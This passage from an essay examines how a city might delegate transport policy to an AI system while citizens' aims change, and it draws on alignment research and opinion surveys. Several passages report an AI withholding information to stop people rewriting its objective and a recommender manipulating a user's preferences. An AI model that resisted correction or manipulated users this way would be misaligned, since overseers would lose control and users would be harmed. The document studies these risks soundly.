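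That last step goes too far, because setting a limit takes less knowledge than stating a trade-off. A council may suspect that noise at night will matter without knowing how many minutes of commuting time a quieter night is worth. The limit only has to trigger a meeting where people can work that out. If the council sets the limit too low, the meeting wastes an evening, whereas a wrong trade-off could ruin the street.

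The expiry date and the petition don't require a list of harms. A petition works when residents notice a problem and know what caused it. The expiry date is the main protection against losses that people don't connect with the scheme, such as shops closing one by one, but it helps only if somebody looks for those losses. The panel could ask residents what has changed about their street before showing them any figures. It could then add new limits, much as the EU's water officials developed their indicators while using them.

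None of this helps much with irreversible harm. By the time the authority expires, the shops may be gone for good. The council would need a map drawn beforehand, or a trial small enough that the losses are tolerable. This part of the objection seems right, and it is a reason to give the system less freedom over demolition than over traffic lights.

### Whether constant review makes policy unstable

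Adding more triggers catches more kinds of harm but also causes more needless reviews. Suppose a delegation has ten triggers, each with a one in ten chance of being set off by accident in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one needless review in a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Residents could hardly plan around a transport policy that was reviewed that often, and an aim that protects people's plans loses much of its value if they expect it to change.

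A review doesn't have to change anything, though, and most changes needn't affect the aim. World Bank slides on this style of governance cite a rule of thumb from Idris Jala, a former Malaysian minister, that officials carry out about 30 per cent of their plans exactly as written and revise the rest along the way. The rule concerns plans, not aims, but it suggests that governments already revise their means a lot. In EU water policy, the 2015 deadline stayed in the law while the guidance on how to meet it kept changing.

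The council could also require the panel to give a year's notice before a new target takes effect, but let it stop a harmful scheme at once. Some protections might be exempt from the ordinary review. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge the worry that open-ended rules could make rights depend on shifting preferences, and they answer that governments which have to justify themselves to their peers are still accountable. Someone whose rights are at stake may reasonably want a firmer guarantee, such as a court that can overrule the panel.

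Well-organised groups can also use reviews to keep fighting decisions they have lost. A motorists' association could petition the council every month with 200 signatures. The council can allow only one petition a year on the same grounds unless there is new evidence, but then it needs somebody impartial to decide what counts as new.

In practice, the greater danger may be that aims change too little. Edenhofer and Kowarsch observe that many governments probably don't want critical evaluations of their policies, and that some oppose studies of how those policies turned out. A council that has promised faster commutes has the same motive to renew the system's authority without reading the report. A law could make this harder by requiring the panel to publish the best rejected scheme, and explain why the panel still rejects it, before the council can vote on renewal.

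## Can citizens state their trade-offs in advance?

A city could skip most of these reviews if residents could say at the start how much they would give up for a shorter commute. Defenders of the division of labour have a strong reply to the pragmatist, because when people state their trade-offs along with their aim, whoever chooses the means already knows what to do if those means require a large sacrifice. A shopper might ask a friend to buy a coat if it costs less than €80. If the price is €95, the friend doesn't buy it, and the shopper hasn't changed her mind.

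If this is right, much of what pragmatists call revising an aim is just carrying it out. The reply works well when people learn how large a drawback is that they had already considered. It works less well when they discover a drawback they hadn't considered, or when living with the result changes how much they value things.

### Costs that residents listed

The figures in this example are invented, and all of them are amounts per resident per year. Suppose residents value each minute off the daily commute at €20, and saving m minutes costs 2m² euros. The cost covers taxes, roadworks and everything else residents put on their list, such as noise at night. It rises faster than the time saved because the city makes the easy improvements first. The net value in euros is

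20m − 2m²

Meeting a rigid ten-minute target yields 200 − 200 = €0, so the city would tear up its roads for no net benefit. A system given the trade-off stops when saving more time would cost more than €20 a minute. Saving m minutes costs 2m² euros, so the marginal cost is the derivative, 4m euros a minute, which reaches €20 at five minutes. Stopping there yields 100 − 50 = €50.

Now suppose the cost turns out to be twice as high, at 4m². The ten-minute target loses €200. The system with the trade-off stops at two and a half minutes and still yields 50 − 25 = €25. Residents have learned something important about costs but have no reason to change their instructions. In this case the reply succeeds, and a review would only confirm what the system had done.

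Residents can also attach conditions to their trade-offs. For example, they might give noise more weight in summer, when their windows are open. So people whose trade-offs vary with circumstances can still state them in advance, as long as they can say which circumstances matter.

### Costs that nobody listed

Suppose the scheme also stops neighbours from talking outside their front doors. Nobody listed this loss in advance, but once residents see it, they value it at €12 for each minute saved. The true net value is 20m − 2m² − 12m, or 8m − 2m². Saving five minutes yields 40 − 50 = −€10, while the best choice, two minutes, yields 16 − 8 = €8. The system still has the old formula, so it will report a gain of €50 for five minutes.

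These residents may not have changed their values. Nobody asked them about conversation at the start, and they might have given the same figure then. A review that found this omission would be worth up to €18 per resident a year, minus the cost of holding it, provided the city can still undo part of the scheme.

Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in contracts. A complete contingent contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation, so that the agent's interests always matched those of the person who hired it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why people can rarely write one. They can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court may be unable to verify some of what matters. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens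 if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, and that designers should plan for this instead of treating it as an accident.

People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose. If they expect to know more later, they may do better to settle some terms now and renegotiate the rest. This argument for revisable delegation does not depend on Dewey. But renegotiation can be expensive, because a party who benefits from the old terms may want payment for giving them up. The company that supplies the commuting system, for example, might charge the council for changing the target. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider a powerful AI system that expects people to rewrite its objective and withholds information to prevent this.

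Contracts work despite their gaps partly because people fill in what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will knock it over. A human worker would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it, because she knows that her employer or a court would hold her responsible for breaking it, or that she would feel guilty. The norms of her community supply implied terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to interpret such norms too.

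Implied terms cover what a community already regards as wrong, so they would help if a system were about to demolish a war memorial to straighten a bus lane. They would help less with the lost conversations, because no norm forbids a council to make a road busier and the residents hadn't yet noticed that they minded.

A council can partly protect itself without knowing what it has missed. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, whose work Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI, showed that strong rewards for what is easy to measure can harm what isn't. A teacher paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, the council could give the system a price of €14 a minute instead of €20, so that it stops at three and a half minutes. If the €12 harm exists, the scheme yields €3.50 instead of losing €10. If it doesn't, the scheme yields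 €45.50 instead of €50. The precaution is fairly cheap, though the council has to guess how large a margin to leave.

### How much harm an incomplete list can do

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually can't improve the listed features without making the unlisted ones worse. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but list only two of them. Whichever two they choose, the total value rises for a while and then falls below where it began.

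The paper proves that, under certain conditions, any fixed and incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off without limit. The conditions are roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unlisted feature can get bad enough. The commuting example is milder because the unlisted harm grows only with the minutes saved, and the listed costs stop the system at five minutes.

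Updating the objective can prevent the worst outcomes. The person lists what matters most to her in the current situation and revises the list as the situation changes. A council might leave noise out while the streets are quiet and add it once they get louder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that these updates make the person better off if the robot doesn't damage unlisted features for no gain and doesn't change the world faster than she can react. But the person's values never change in their model, and her only problem is that she can't list them all at once. The result therefore supports reviewing instructions but is not evidence about whether people's values change.

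A more capable delegate may make omissions more dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and they prove this under stated conditions. To make such an objective safe, people would have to supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour would be safe under the same conditions, because doing great damage takes competence.

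Their argument concerns extremely capable systems in complex surroundings, and a system that can only retime traffic lights is far less capable. In their model, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Still, a cleverer delegate seems to need more careful instructions if it takes them literally, which is the opposite of what people might have hoped.

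### Why a complete list would still need interpreting

Even if the residents had listed conversation in the street, somebody would still have to decide whether a nod to a neighbour counts. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle how they apply to a particular case. They can conflict or be too broad, and the relevant facts can be unclear. Adding more principles doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide which takes precedence.

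Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure the gap in two datasets that developers use to train chatbots. Each item is a pair of answers to the same prompt, and a person has marked the better one. The researchers took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. Where the principles agreed, people still chose the other answer 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and about 14 per cent in the other.

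These disagreements are hard to interpret, since the people hadn't been working from this list and GPT-4o may have misread a principle. The conflicts are more directly relevant to delegation, because whoever applies the list has to choose between the conflicting principles. Buyl and colleagues also estimated the priority each judge gave to each principle. GPT-4o ranked between a quarter and about a third of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human judges. So a council that gave the same list to two delegates could get two different policies.

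Prices leave less to interpret than principles do, but €20 a minute doesn't settle whether saving ten people one minute each is as good as saving one person ten minutes, or whether a minute standing on a crowded bus counts the same as a minute in a seat. Residents could settle both points if somebody raised them. Razeghi warns that tests on prepared examples can miss choices that a system makes only when it produces its own answers. A council that tested the commuting system on ten sample schemes might not discover how the system interprets "quiet" in the schemes it designs itself. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, so that other people can check.

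### When the values themselves change

Even if there were no unlisted harm, residents might live with the five-minute scheme for two years and come to value a saved minute at €10 instead of €20, perhaps because they found that they spent the extra time looking at their phones. By the new valuation, a two-and-a-half-minute scheme would have been best.

| Minutes saved | Net value at €20 a minute | Net value at €10 a minute |
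|---|---|---|
| 5 | €50 | €0 |
| 2.5 | €37.50 | €12.50 |

We can't decide by arithmetic which column the system should follow. When residents discover a harm they hadn't listed, they can agree that their instructions were mistaken from the start. Here, though, the instructions exactly matched the values of the people who gave them. A defender of fixing aims in advance could add a rule that the system should always follow the residents' latest valuation, but then someone would have to find out what it is, which amounts to reopening the aim.

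The later valuation has the advantage that residents now know what the scheme is like, but experience can also change a valuation without teaching them anything. If the faster road leads people to take jobs farther away, they may come to value a minute at €30 because they now spend so long travelling. The five-minute scheme would then be worth €100, and the system would have a reason to go on to seven and a half minutes. Later valuations can therefore make a scheme look increasingly good just because people have come to depend on it.

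*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how an AI system could come to exploit this. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first one he sees scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it has more than two steps. A system that always uses Bob's initial values won't convert him, but it locks those values in. If Bob were a believer at the start, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories so that he stayed one.

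Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either risked undesirable influence on the person or was so cautious that it would have an AI system do nothing in many settings. They suspect there is no definitive answer, but observe that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without one.

People probably deal with a changed preference partly by asking why it changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should ideally take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and argues that developers need to understand what causes a change. A fall from €20 to €10 after two years on the road deserves more weight than the same fall after a misleading advertising campaign. Even a single resident may not have one figure, because people's preferences have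 layers with different time horizons, as Kanwal and Tran point out. She may want to save every minute she can at eight in the morning and still prefer the old street when she thinks about the next ten years.

A city's values can also change without anyone changing their mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* mentions generational change as one cause. After twenty years, many of the people who agreed on €20 will have died or moved away, and their successors will be living by a price nobody asked them about. This is a reason to reopen the question even if Dewey was wrong about how experience affects values.

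The most defensible rule for a public decision seems to be that the people now living with a scheme should choose, after considering why their valuations differ from the old ones and who has relied on the old ones. They might still keep the €20 figure, because the rule only determines who decides.

### Predicting what citizens would come to think

A capable AI system might make this unnecessary. If it could predict that residents would value the lost conversations at €12 a minute, or that they would come to value a saved minute at €10, it could choose accordingly from the start, and nobody would have to live for years on a street they came to regret. Systems that are uncertain about people's values, like those in assistance games, already make rough estimates of this kind.

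Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers several possible aims for an AI system, including what a person would want if she were rational and informed. This aim would avoid many errors that come from ignorance or poor reasoning, but somebody would have to correct people's actual preferences, not just observe them. Well-informed people may also still want to harm themselves or others. Gabriel notes, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had few opportunities may want less because they have adapted to having little. Similarly, if a system correctly predicted that residents would get used to the traffic, that wouldn't show that the traffic was acceptable.

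Prediction is most useful for harms that residents have not listed. Data from a hundred other towns may show that neighbours talk less on busy streets, and a system with that data can warn residents before the work starts. They can then add conversation to their list. Changes in residents' values are harder to predict. Residents might arrive at three different figures depending on whether they lived with the traffic for five years, read a report about it or argued about it at a public meeting. The system would have to decide which figure counts as what they would come to think.

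Even if the AI gets the figure right, its prediction that residents will revise their aim is not their decision to revise it. A pollster who could forecast every vote correctly would still have no right to cancel the election. When people decide for themselves, they can refuse, they share responsibility for the result, and they may think of reasons they would never have considered if nobody had asked.

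People often let predictions stand in for decisions when little is at stake or the person can't be asked. A friend orders someone's usual coffee, and doctors treat an unconscious patient as they believe she would wish. A defender can cite such cases, but a change to the residents' street matters to them, and they can be asked about it.

The rejoinder is stronger if residents vote to let the system act on its predictions of their aims, because they have then made a decision, much like someone who gives a relative power of attorney. This seems legitimate for small adjustments, as long as residents can withdraw the authority. If they can't, they have fixed an aim in advance, which is to have whatever the system predicts they would want, and they may come to regret that too.

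The system could also tell residents when it predicts they will regret a scheme, explain why, and call for a review before the work begins. This would be especially valuable where the harm can't be undone. Residents might agree with the forecast, or they might still want the road after hearing the reasons.

Someone also has to check the predictions, most obviously by comparing them with what residents decide once they have learned more. A city that relied on the predictions and stopped asking residents would soon have no new decisions to compare them with.

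## Do citizens change their aims when they learn the costs?

The pragmatist objection matters in practice only if people revise their aims when they learn what the means involve. Otherwise, a city would gain little by asking residents about their aims again. Researchers have tracked opinion before and after several costly policies, but an opinion can change in different ways. A resident may come to believe that a road charge reduces traffic, which is a belief about effects. She may start to support the charge, which is support for a means. Or she may come to care more about clean air and less about cheap driving, which is a change in how she ranks her aims.

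Dewey claimed that people's values change as they pursue an end. Only a change in how people rank their aims directly confirms this, because even people with settled values would revise their beliefs and their views of particular means when they got new information.

### The Stockholm congestion charge

Stockholm's mayor promised before the 2002 election that the city would have no road tolls. The Green party then demanded a full-scale trial of tolls in return for supporting the national government, and got one. From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid to cross a line around the inner city on weekdays. Each crossing cost €1 to €2, up to €6 a day (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012, *The Stockholm congestion charges*).

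Traffic across the line fell by about 22 per cent compared with 2005, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent, according to Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*. He compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge:

| Year | People surveyed | Would vote yes (excluding "don't know") |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,600 | 43% |
| 2005 | 1,600 | 34% |
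| 2006, during the trial | 1,600 | 53% |
| 2007 | 3,040 | 65% |
| 2010 | 2,946 | 67% |
| 2011 | 1,837 | 68% |

Some surveys covered the city and others a wider area, but this made a difference of only about three points. In the actual referendum, in September 2006, 53 per cent of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and the combined total was against keeping it. However, the only municipalities that had arranged votes were those where polls showed a majority against the charge. The city brought the charge back in 2007.

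The charge is a means, and support for it rose while beliefs about its effects hardly changed. The share of people who thought the charge reduced congestion rose slightly once it had started, but by 2010 and 2011 that share was back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed at about two-thirds. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who thought the charge had no effect, and it rose from 15 to 53 per cent among drivers who paid often. Eliasson's comparison doesn't measure how people ranked clean air, time and money, so it can't show whether their aims changed.

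Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009), in *The Stockholm congestion – charging trial 2006*, called the improvement in travel times pivotal to the shift, because it was large enough for the public to notice. By 2014 Eliasson doubted that this was the main reason, since people's beliefs about the charge's effects had changed so little. He now thinks that people who have no firm view on a new issue borrow one from a familiar issue. Stockholmers first saw the charge as a tax or an environmental measure, and argued about it in moral terms. After the referendum, all the main parties accepted it and the revenue went towards a new bypass, so it became routine traffic management.

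Eliasson also considers loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Suppose a driver values the time she would gain at €1.50, so she rejects a €2 charge. Once she has the faster journey, losing it might feel like losing €2.50, so she would rather keep paying. If this explanation is right, she became willing to pay more for the same amount of time, but she need not have learned anything about time or money.

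People also noticed little of how their own driving and opinions had changed. The changes in driving they reported imply that car trips across the line fell by 5 to 10 per cent, but private trips actually fell by about 30 per cent. In 2006, 29 per cent of people said they had become more positive about the charge that year. A year later only 13 per cent said so. A review panel that asks residents whether they have changed their minds may therefore get an inaccurate answer.

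Edinburgh voted on a road charge before trying it, and a clear majority said no, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* by the campaign group Transport & Environment. Comparing only Edinburgh and Stockholm gives weak evidence, but Eliasson also reports that attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which hadn't tried congestion charging, resembled those in Stockholm before its trial, although people in all three cities had similar concerns about the environment.

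### Germany's heating law and its climate target

In Germany, opinion has mostly moved the other way. German law sets a target of climate neutrality by 2045, when the country may emit no more greenhouse gas than nature and technology remove. To help reach it, parliament passed a law in September 2023 requiring newly installed heating systems to get at least 65 per cent of their energy from renewable sources, at first in new buildings and some years later in existing ones. While politicians were still arguing about the plan, 45 per cent of voters agreed with it in general and 49 per cent didn't, according to a poll in Clean Energy Wire's *Majority of Germans feel poorly informed about heating transition plans*. Two-thirds worried that the measures would overburden them financially.

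These worries only partly matched what people stood to pay. Bechtel, Blossey and Michel (2026), in *Not in My Basement*, surveyed 2,377 people around the end of 2024 and found that support for the law averaged 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 11. A third of the sample owned homes with fossil-fuel heating, but 46 per cent said the law affected their household's finances. Among voters for the far-right AfD, 37 per cent owned such homes and 60 per cent reported a financial effect. Nearly two-thirds of Green voters who owned such homes reported no financial effect. RIFS's *How Populists Undermined the Building Energy Act* (2025) blames populist tactics and misinformation for distorting the debate. Many Germans therefore turned against a means because of what they expected it to cost, and those expectations were closely tied to the party they supported.

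The research institute RWI questioned the same 3,724 people every year from 2021 to 2024. *Entwicklung der Einstellungen gegenüber umweltpolitischen Maßnahmen zwischen 2021 und 2024* (2025) reports that the share who named the environment and climate as one of Germany's two biggest problems fell from 59 to 39 per cent. Someone may name the economy simply because it has got worse, so the list of problems isn't quite a ranking of aims. People were turning against particular means. Support for banning new oil heating fell from 66 to 60 per cent between 2022 and 2024, but support for expanding renewable energy stayed close to 90 per cent.

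Another RWI question comes closer to a ranking. In late 2025, about 52 per cent of people said they would accept lower economic growth to protect the climate, down from nearly 65 per cent in 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fewer people in Germany ready to accept economic losses to save climate*. Beliefs don't seem to explain the fall, since nearly 94 per cent still thought climate change was real and that figure had been steady since 2021. (A Hamburg survey in Climate Matters' *Results from Down2Earth survey* found that doubts had risen to 26 per cent, so the wording may matter.)

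This is the best evidence in the German data that aims changed, but it's not clear that learning about costs changed them. Germany's economy did badly over these years. A person might always have been willing to give up more growth when there was plenty than when there was little, in which case her circumstances changed but her values didn't. The question also doesn't cover heating or any other means.

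Support for the climate target itself is still fairly strong. Eßer and Frondel surveyed 2,590 people in late 2025 for *Klimaneutralität im Meinungsbild* (2026). Of the half who answered without an introductory text, 71 per cent thought the 2045 target was right, with small reservations or none. In an Insa poll of 1,001 voters a few months later, 53 per cent preferred 2050 and 32 per cent wanted to keep 2045 (osna.fm, *German Voters Favor Postponing Climate Neutrality Goal to 2050, Poll Shows*, 2026). The two results are compatible, because someone can think a target is right and still want five more years to reach it. Neither poll shows whether people used to want something different.

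Clean Energy Wire (2026) reports that, in a panel of about 6,500 people, support for Germany's energy transition as a whole fell to 60 per cent in spring 2026 from 69 per cent five years earlier. "The energy transition as a whole" covers both the aim and the means, so people may have had either in mind.

### Experiments that tell people the cost

So much else happened in Germany between 2021 and 2026 that polls can't isolate the effect of learning about costs. Experiments can, by choosing at random who receives the information. In early 2024, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann showed 2,668 German homeowners and landlords either no text or one of three short texts about the heating law (*Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, 2025). The longest described the law's bans, deadlines, subsidies and fines of up to €50,000.

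People who read the longest text got about one more question right in a twelve-question quiz. Their agreement that the law was sensible barely changed, by −0.04 points on a five-point scale (standard error 0.07), so a shift of more than about 0.2 in either direction is unlikely. The texts didn't change how people ranked their aims for government either, but those who ranked the environment first rated the law 0.87 points higher than others did.

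Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann conclude that ideology matters more than knowledge. Their result is weaker evidence against the pragmatists than it sounds, because the texts never gave the total cost of a new heating system, and the good and bad news may have cancelled out. Dewey also thought that people learn by acting, and reading 161 words involves very little action.

Bechtel and colleagues ran two experiments that measured support for a means, heating policy, rather than an aim. In one, they asked people to rate a hypothetical reform that cost each household between €10,000 and €40,000, and varied the subsidy, the deadline and the party that endorsed it. Even the most favourable version would not have won a majority. In the other, they told some people that the existing law helped the climate and others that it imposed excessive costs. The first group was no more supportive than the second.

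Matthew Kotchen, Kevin Boyle and Anthony Leiserowitz (2013) asked 2,034 American adults about cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by 17 per cent by 2020. They estimated that households would be willing to pay $79 to $89 a year for it on average, and the figure changed little whether the question mentioned a carbon tax, tradable permits or regulation. This supports the view that citizens can state their trade-offs in advance, although a single interview can't show whether people would give the same figures after paying for a few years.

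Björn Bremer and Reto Bürgisser studied attitudes to government debt in four European countries. People liked the idea of lower debt, but support fell significantly when the question mentioned the spending cuts or tax rises needed to achieve it. So people do withdraw support for an aim when they learn what it requires, but their values needn't have changed, because the first question left out something they already cared about.

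### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the questions again. This is much closer to what Dewey wanted from public discussion than a survey experiment is.

Eight Texas electricity companies held such polls between 1996 and 1998. After customers spent a weekend hearing about the costs, the average share willing to pay more on their bills for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. This looks like a change in how people ranked money and clean energy, though some of them may have learned only that the extra cost was smaller than they had feared, which is a change in belief about effects.

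In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend and compared them with a control group. The most divisive proposals of both parties generally lost support, and a year later the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote. The changes were mostly in support for means, such as particular taxes and benefits.

Simon Niemeyer studied a jury of twelve Australians considering what to do about a controversial road through a rainforest in Queensland, and measured their values separately from their policy preferences. Over several days the jurors changed their minds about the road, but he concluded that their values had changed much less. He thought discussion had freed them from symbolic arguments that had led them to favour options that served those values badly. Twelve people are too few to generalise from, but the result suggests that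 a group can revise its plans a great deal while keeping roughly the same aims.

### When opinion moves against policy

After a government spends more on something, the public often wants it to spend less. Christopher Wlezien (1995) compared this with a thermostat, which turns the heating down when the room gets warm. In his model

R = P* − P

In Wlezien's model, how much more policy people say they want (R) is the amount they would like (P*) minus the amount they have (P). If people would like spending of 100 and get 80, they ask for 20 more. If spending then rises to 105, they ask for 5 less. Wlezien found that American opinion on defence and social programmes broadly fitted the model.

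In the model, nobody's aim has changed, because P* is 100 throughout. But an opponent of the government could easily read the change from 20 to −5 as a sign that the public has learned what a policy costs and regrets it.

The German panel may include an example of the thermostat effect. Between 2022 and 2024, support fell by 10 points for *stronger* subsidies for alternative heating and by 13 for *increasingly strict* efficiency rules. Both questions were about whether people want more than they have. When the question was about a fixed measure, support fell less: by only 3 points for banning new gas heating, and not at all for a tax deduction for renovating buildings. RWI doesn't draw this comparison, and five questions aren't many, but the pattern is what the thermostat effect would predict.

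A researcher could test whether P* itself has moved by waiting until policy returns to its old level. If spending goes back to 80 and people again want 20 more, their aim is still 100. If they now want only 5 more, their aim has fallen to 85.

People's aims do seem to change on some issues. Mary Layton Atkinson, James Stimson and colleagues (2021) found that American opinion moves against the direction of policy, like a thermostat, mainly where the parties disagree about how much government should do. On questions such as equal rights for women, opinion moved in one direction for decades. That shift more plausibly reflects a change in values, but some of it comes from younger people replacing older ones, and it isn't clear what costs, if any, people learned about.

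### Preferences that depend on the question

All these studies assume that people already have a preference for the researcher to find. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a bigger win. Many students chose the safer bet but named a higher selling price for the riskier one, and 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. Similarly, residents might choose a quiet street over a fast road but put a higher price on the fast road.

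Experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) played students an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. The students then named the lowest payment they would accept, which averaged about 40 cents in the first group and about 60 in the second. The gap persisted as they heard more of the noise. Both groups asked for more money to listen for longer, so their answers looked consistent. Later experiments with ordinary consumer goods found much weaker effects, so the 2003 study doesn't show that every price is arbitrary.

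If people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them, the original figures that a delegate follows may reflect the wording of the questionnaire residents answered. This supports the pragmatists' doubts about aims stated beforehand, but the same doubt applies to revised aims. At a review meeting, residents also hear somebody's figure first and choose from options somebody else has described. Their new answer may differ from the old one only because someone asked the question differently.

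Dewey could reply that he never thought people discover values ready-made, and that they can construct them well or badly. This seems right, but it means a revised aim deserves more weight only if people had better information, more time or a chance to hear from those affected. A council could also ask the same question with two different wordings at each review. If the answers differ more between wordings than from one review to the next, there is little reason to think that anyone has revised an aim.

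### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes people who stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing why, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. They may sincerely report a new preference, but they have learned nothing about the thing they gave up. A public that drops a climate target after years of failure may have learned that the target wasn't worth its cost, or may just be making failure easier to bear.

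People can also come to like things because they have to live with them. The psychologist Kristin Laurin (2018) found that San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before, though they had hardly had time to learn anything new about it. Stockholm's residents may have come to like their congestion charge partly for this reason.

Elster suggested one way of telling resignation from learning, which is to see whether the old preference returns when the option does. On its own this isn't enough, because a person who gave up an aim only because of its cost will also want it again when the cost disappears, like the walker at the ditch when someone brings a plank. It helps to ask her beforehand whether she would want it if it cost nothing:

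| Why she gave up the aim | Would she want it if it cost nothing? | What she does if it later costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It cost too much | Yes | Takes it |
| She came to value it less | No | Declines it |
| Sour grapes | No | Takes it |

Two other signs can help distinguish learning from sour grapes when nobody can make the aim free. The first is the news that came just before the change. Learning should follow news about the aim's drawbacks, even if the aim is still within reach, while sour grapes should follow news that it is out of reach. The second is how much of her opinion changed. Someone who has learned that grapes are expensive can still admit that they taste good, but the fox finds fault with the grapes themselves.

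Stockholm passes one of these tests by accident. The city switched the charge off at the end of July 2006, so voters could keep it off by voting no in September. A majority voted to bring it back, so they can't simply have been accepting something inevitable. The later rise in support from 53 to 65 per cent is more doubtful evidence, because people were asked after the charge had returned, when they had no vote on it.

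Support for Germany's exit from coal fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 64 per cent during the energy crisis of 2022, and was back at 76 per cent by 2024. This full recovery makes a lasting change in values unlikely. The exit may have seemed too expensive for a while, or people may have stopped wanting it because it looked unrealistic. RWI didn't ask whether they would have wanted it at no cost, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

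Eßer and Frondel found that 96 per cent of Germans expected the country to miss its 2045 target for climate neutrality, yet a large majority still thought the target was right. The 13 per cent who thought it was wrong look more like the fox who couldn't reach the grapes and called them sour. Of these opponents, 90 per cent said that climate neutrality was too expensive, 84 per cent that a climate-neutral economy was impossible, and 58 per cent that it wasn't necessary anyway. But some of them may never have wanted climate neutrality, and a single interview can't distinguish them from people who gave up on it.

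The share of Germans willing to trade growth for the climate has fallen, but we don't yet know why. If it stays near 52 per cent after the economy recovers, people have probably changed how they rank the two. If it returns to 65 per cent, they were probably responding to hard times. Sour grapes can't easily explain the Texas polls, because people there became keener on something they would have to pay for. The briefings and the company of other participants might explain that change.

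A council could collect better evidence than any of these studies offer. Before authorising a commuting scheme, it could ask residents how they rank time, quiet and money, what effects they expect, and whether they would want a shorter commute if it had no drawbacks. It could then start the scheme in randomly chosen districts and ask the same people again after two years. To detect a difference of five percentage points between two equal groups, it would need about 1,600 people in each if their answers were independent, and more in practice because neighbours share the same traffic. Residents would also have to learn how the scheme had affected their streets, which depends partly on what the AI system reports.

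## What citizens learn when an AI system chooses the means

Citizens learn a good deal about the drawbacks of an ordinary transport department's plans without anyone setting out to inform them. An engineer grumbles to a councillor, two offices quarrel over a bus lane, and residents write angry letters. Some of this happens only because people are choosing the means. If an AI system takes over that work, citizens may lose some of this information, though they may also learn things that no department ever told them.

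Pragmatists could make three objections to the system. Feedback may go missing, because no person sees the options that the system rejected. The system may filter feedback by determining which drawbacks people hear about. Or it may steer feedback by changing what people want until they no longer mind the drawbacks. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the others. Publishing the rejected options, for example, does not protect people from a persuasive chatbot.

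### How costs reach the public now

Officials often learn of a plan's drawbacks before anyone else, because they work through the options. A planner who draws a route past a school can object to her manager, tell a councillor or talk to a journalist. Delegation mostly removes this feedback if an AI system draws the routes and staff only check the finished plan. Officials can still provide it if they compare several schemes and have the time, knowledge and job security to object. The system can also list drawbacks, without risking a job, but the list goes to the people who run the system, and they can switch it off.

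Bargaining over options also reveals their drawbacks. If the transport office wants faster roads and the health office wants quieter ones, each has to explain what the other's plan would damage. If an AI system weighs speed against noise in one calculation, the offices never have this argument. But if the system gives both offices ten workable schemes, with the time saved and the noise on each street, they can have a better argument than before.

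Residents can still complain under delegation, because they still hear the traffic. Complaining may get easier, since a system can take complaints at any hour and in any language. What the council learns depends on how the system handles complaints that fit no category, and on whether anyone who can change the aim reads the result. Residents also have to notice that something has changed, which may be hard if a system retimes a hundred signals slightly every week and the street gets worse gradually.

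Published accounts could improve the most, because a department rarely writes down every scheme it considered, whereas an AI system can easily record them all. But this will happen only if somebody requires it and the published reasons are the ones that actually determined the choice.

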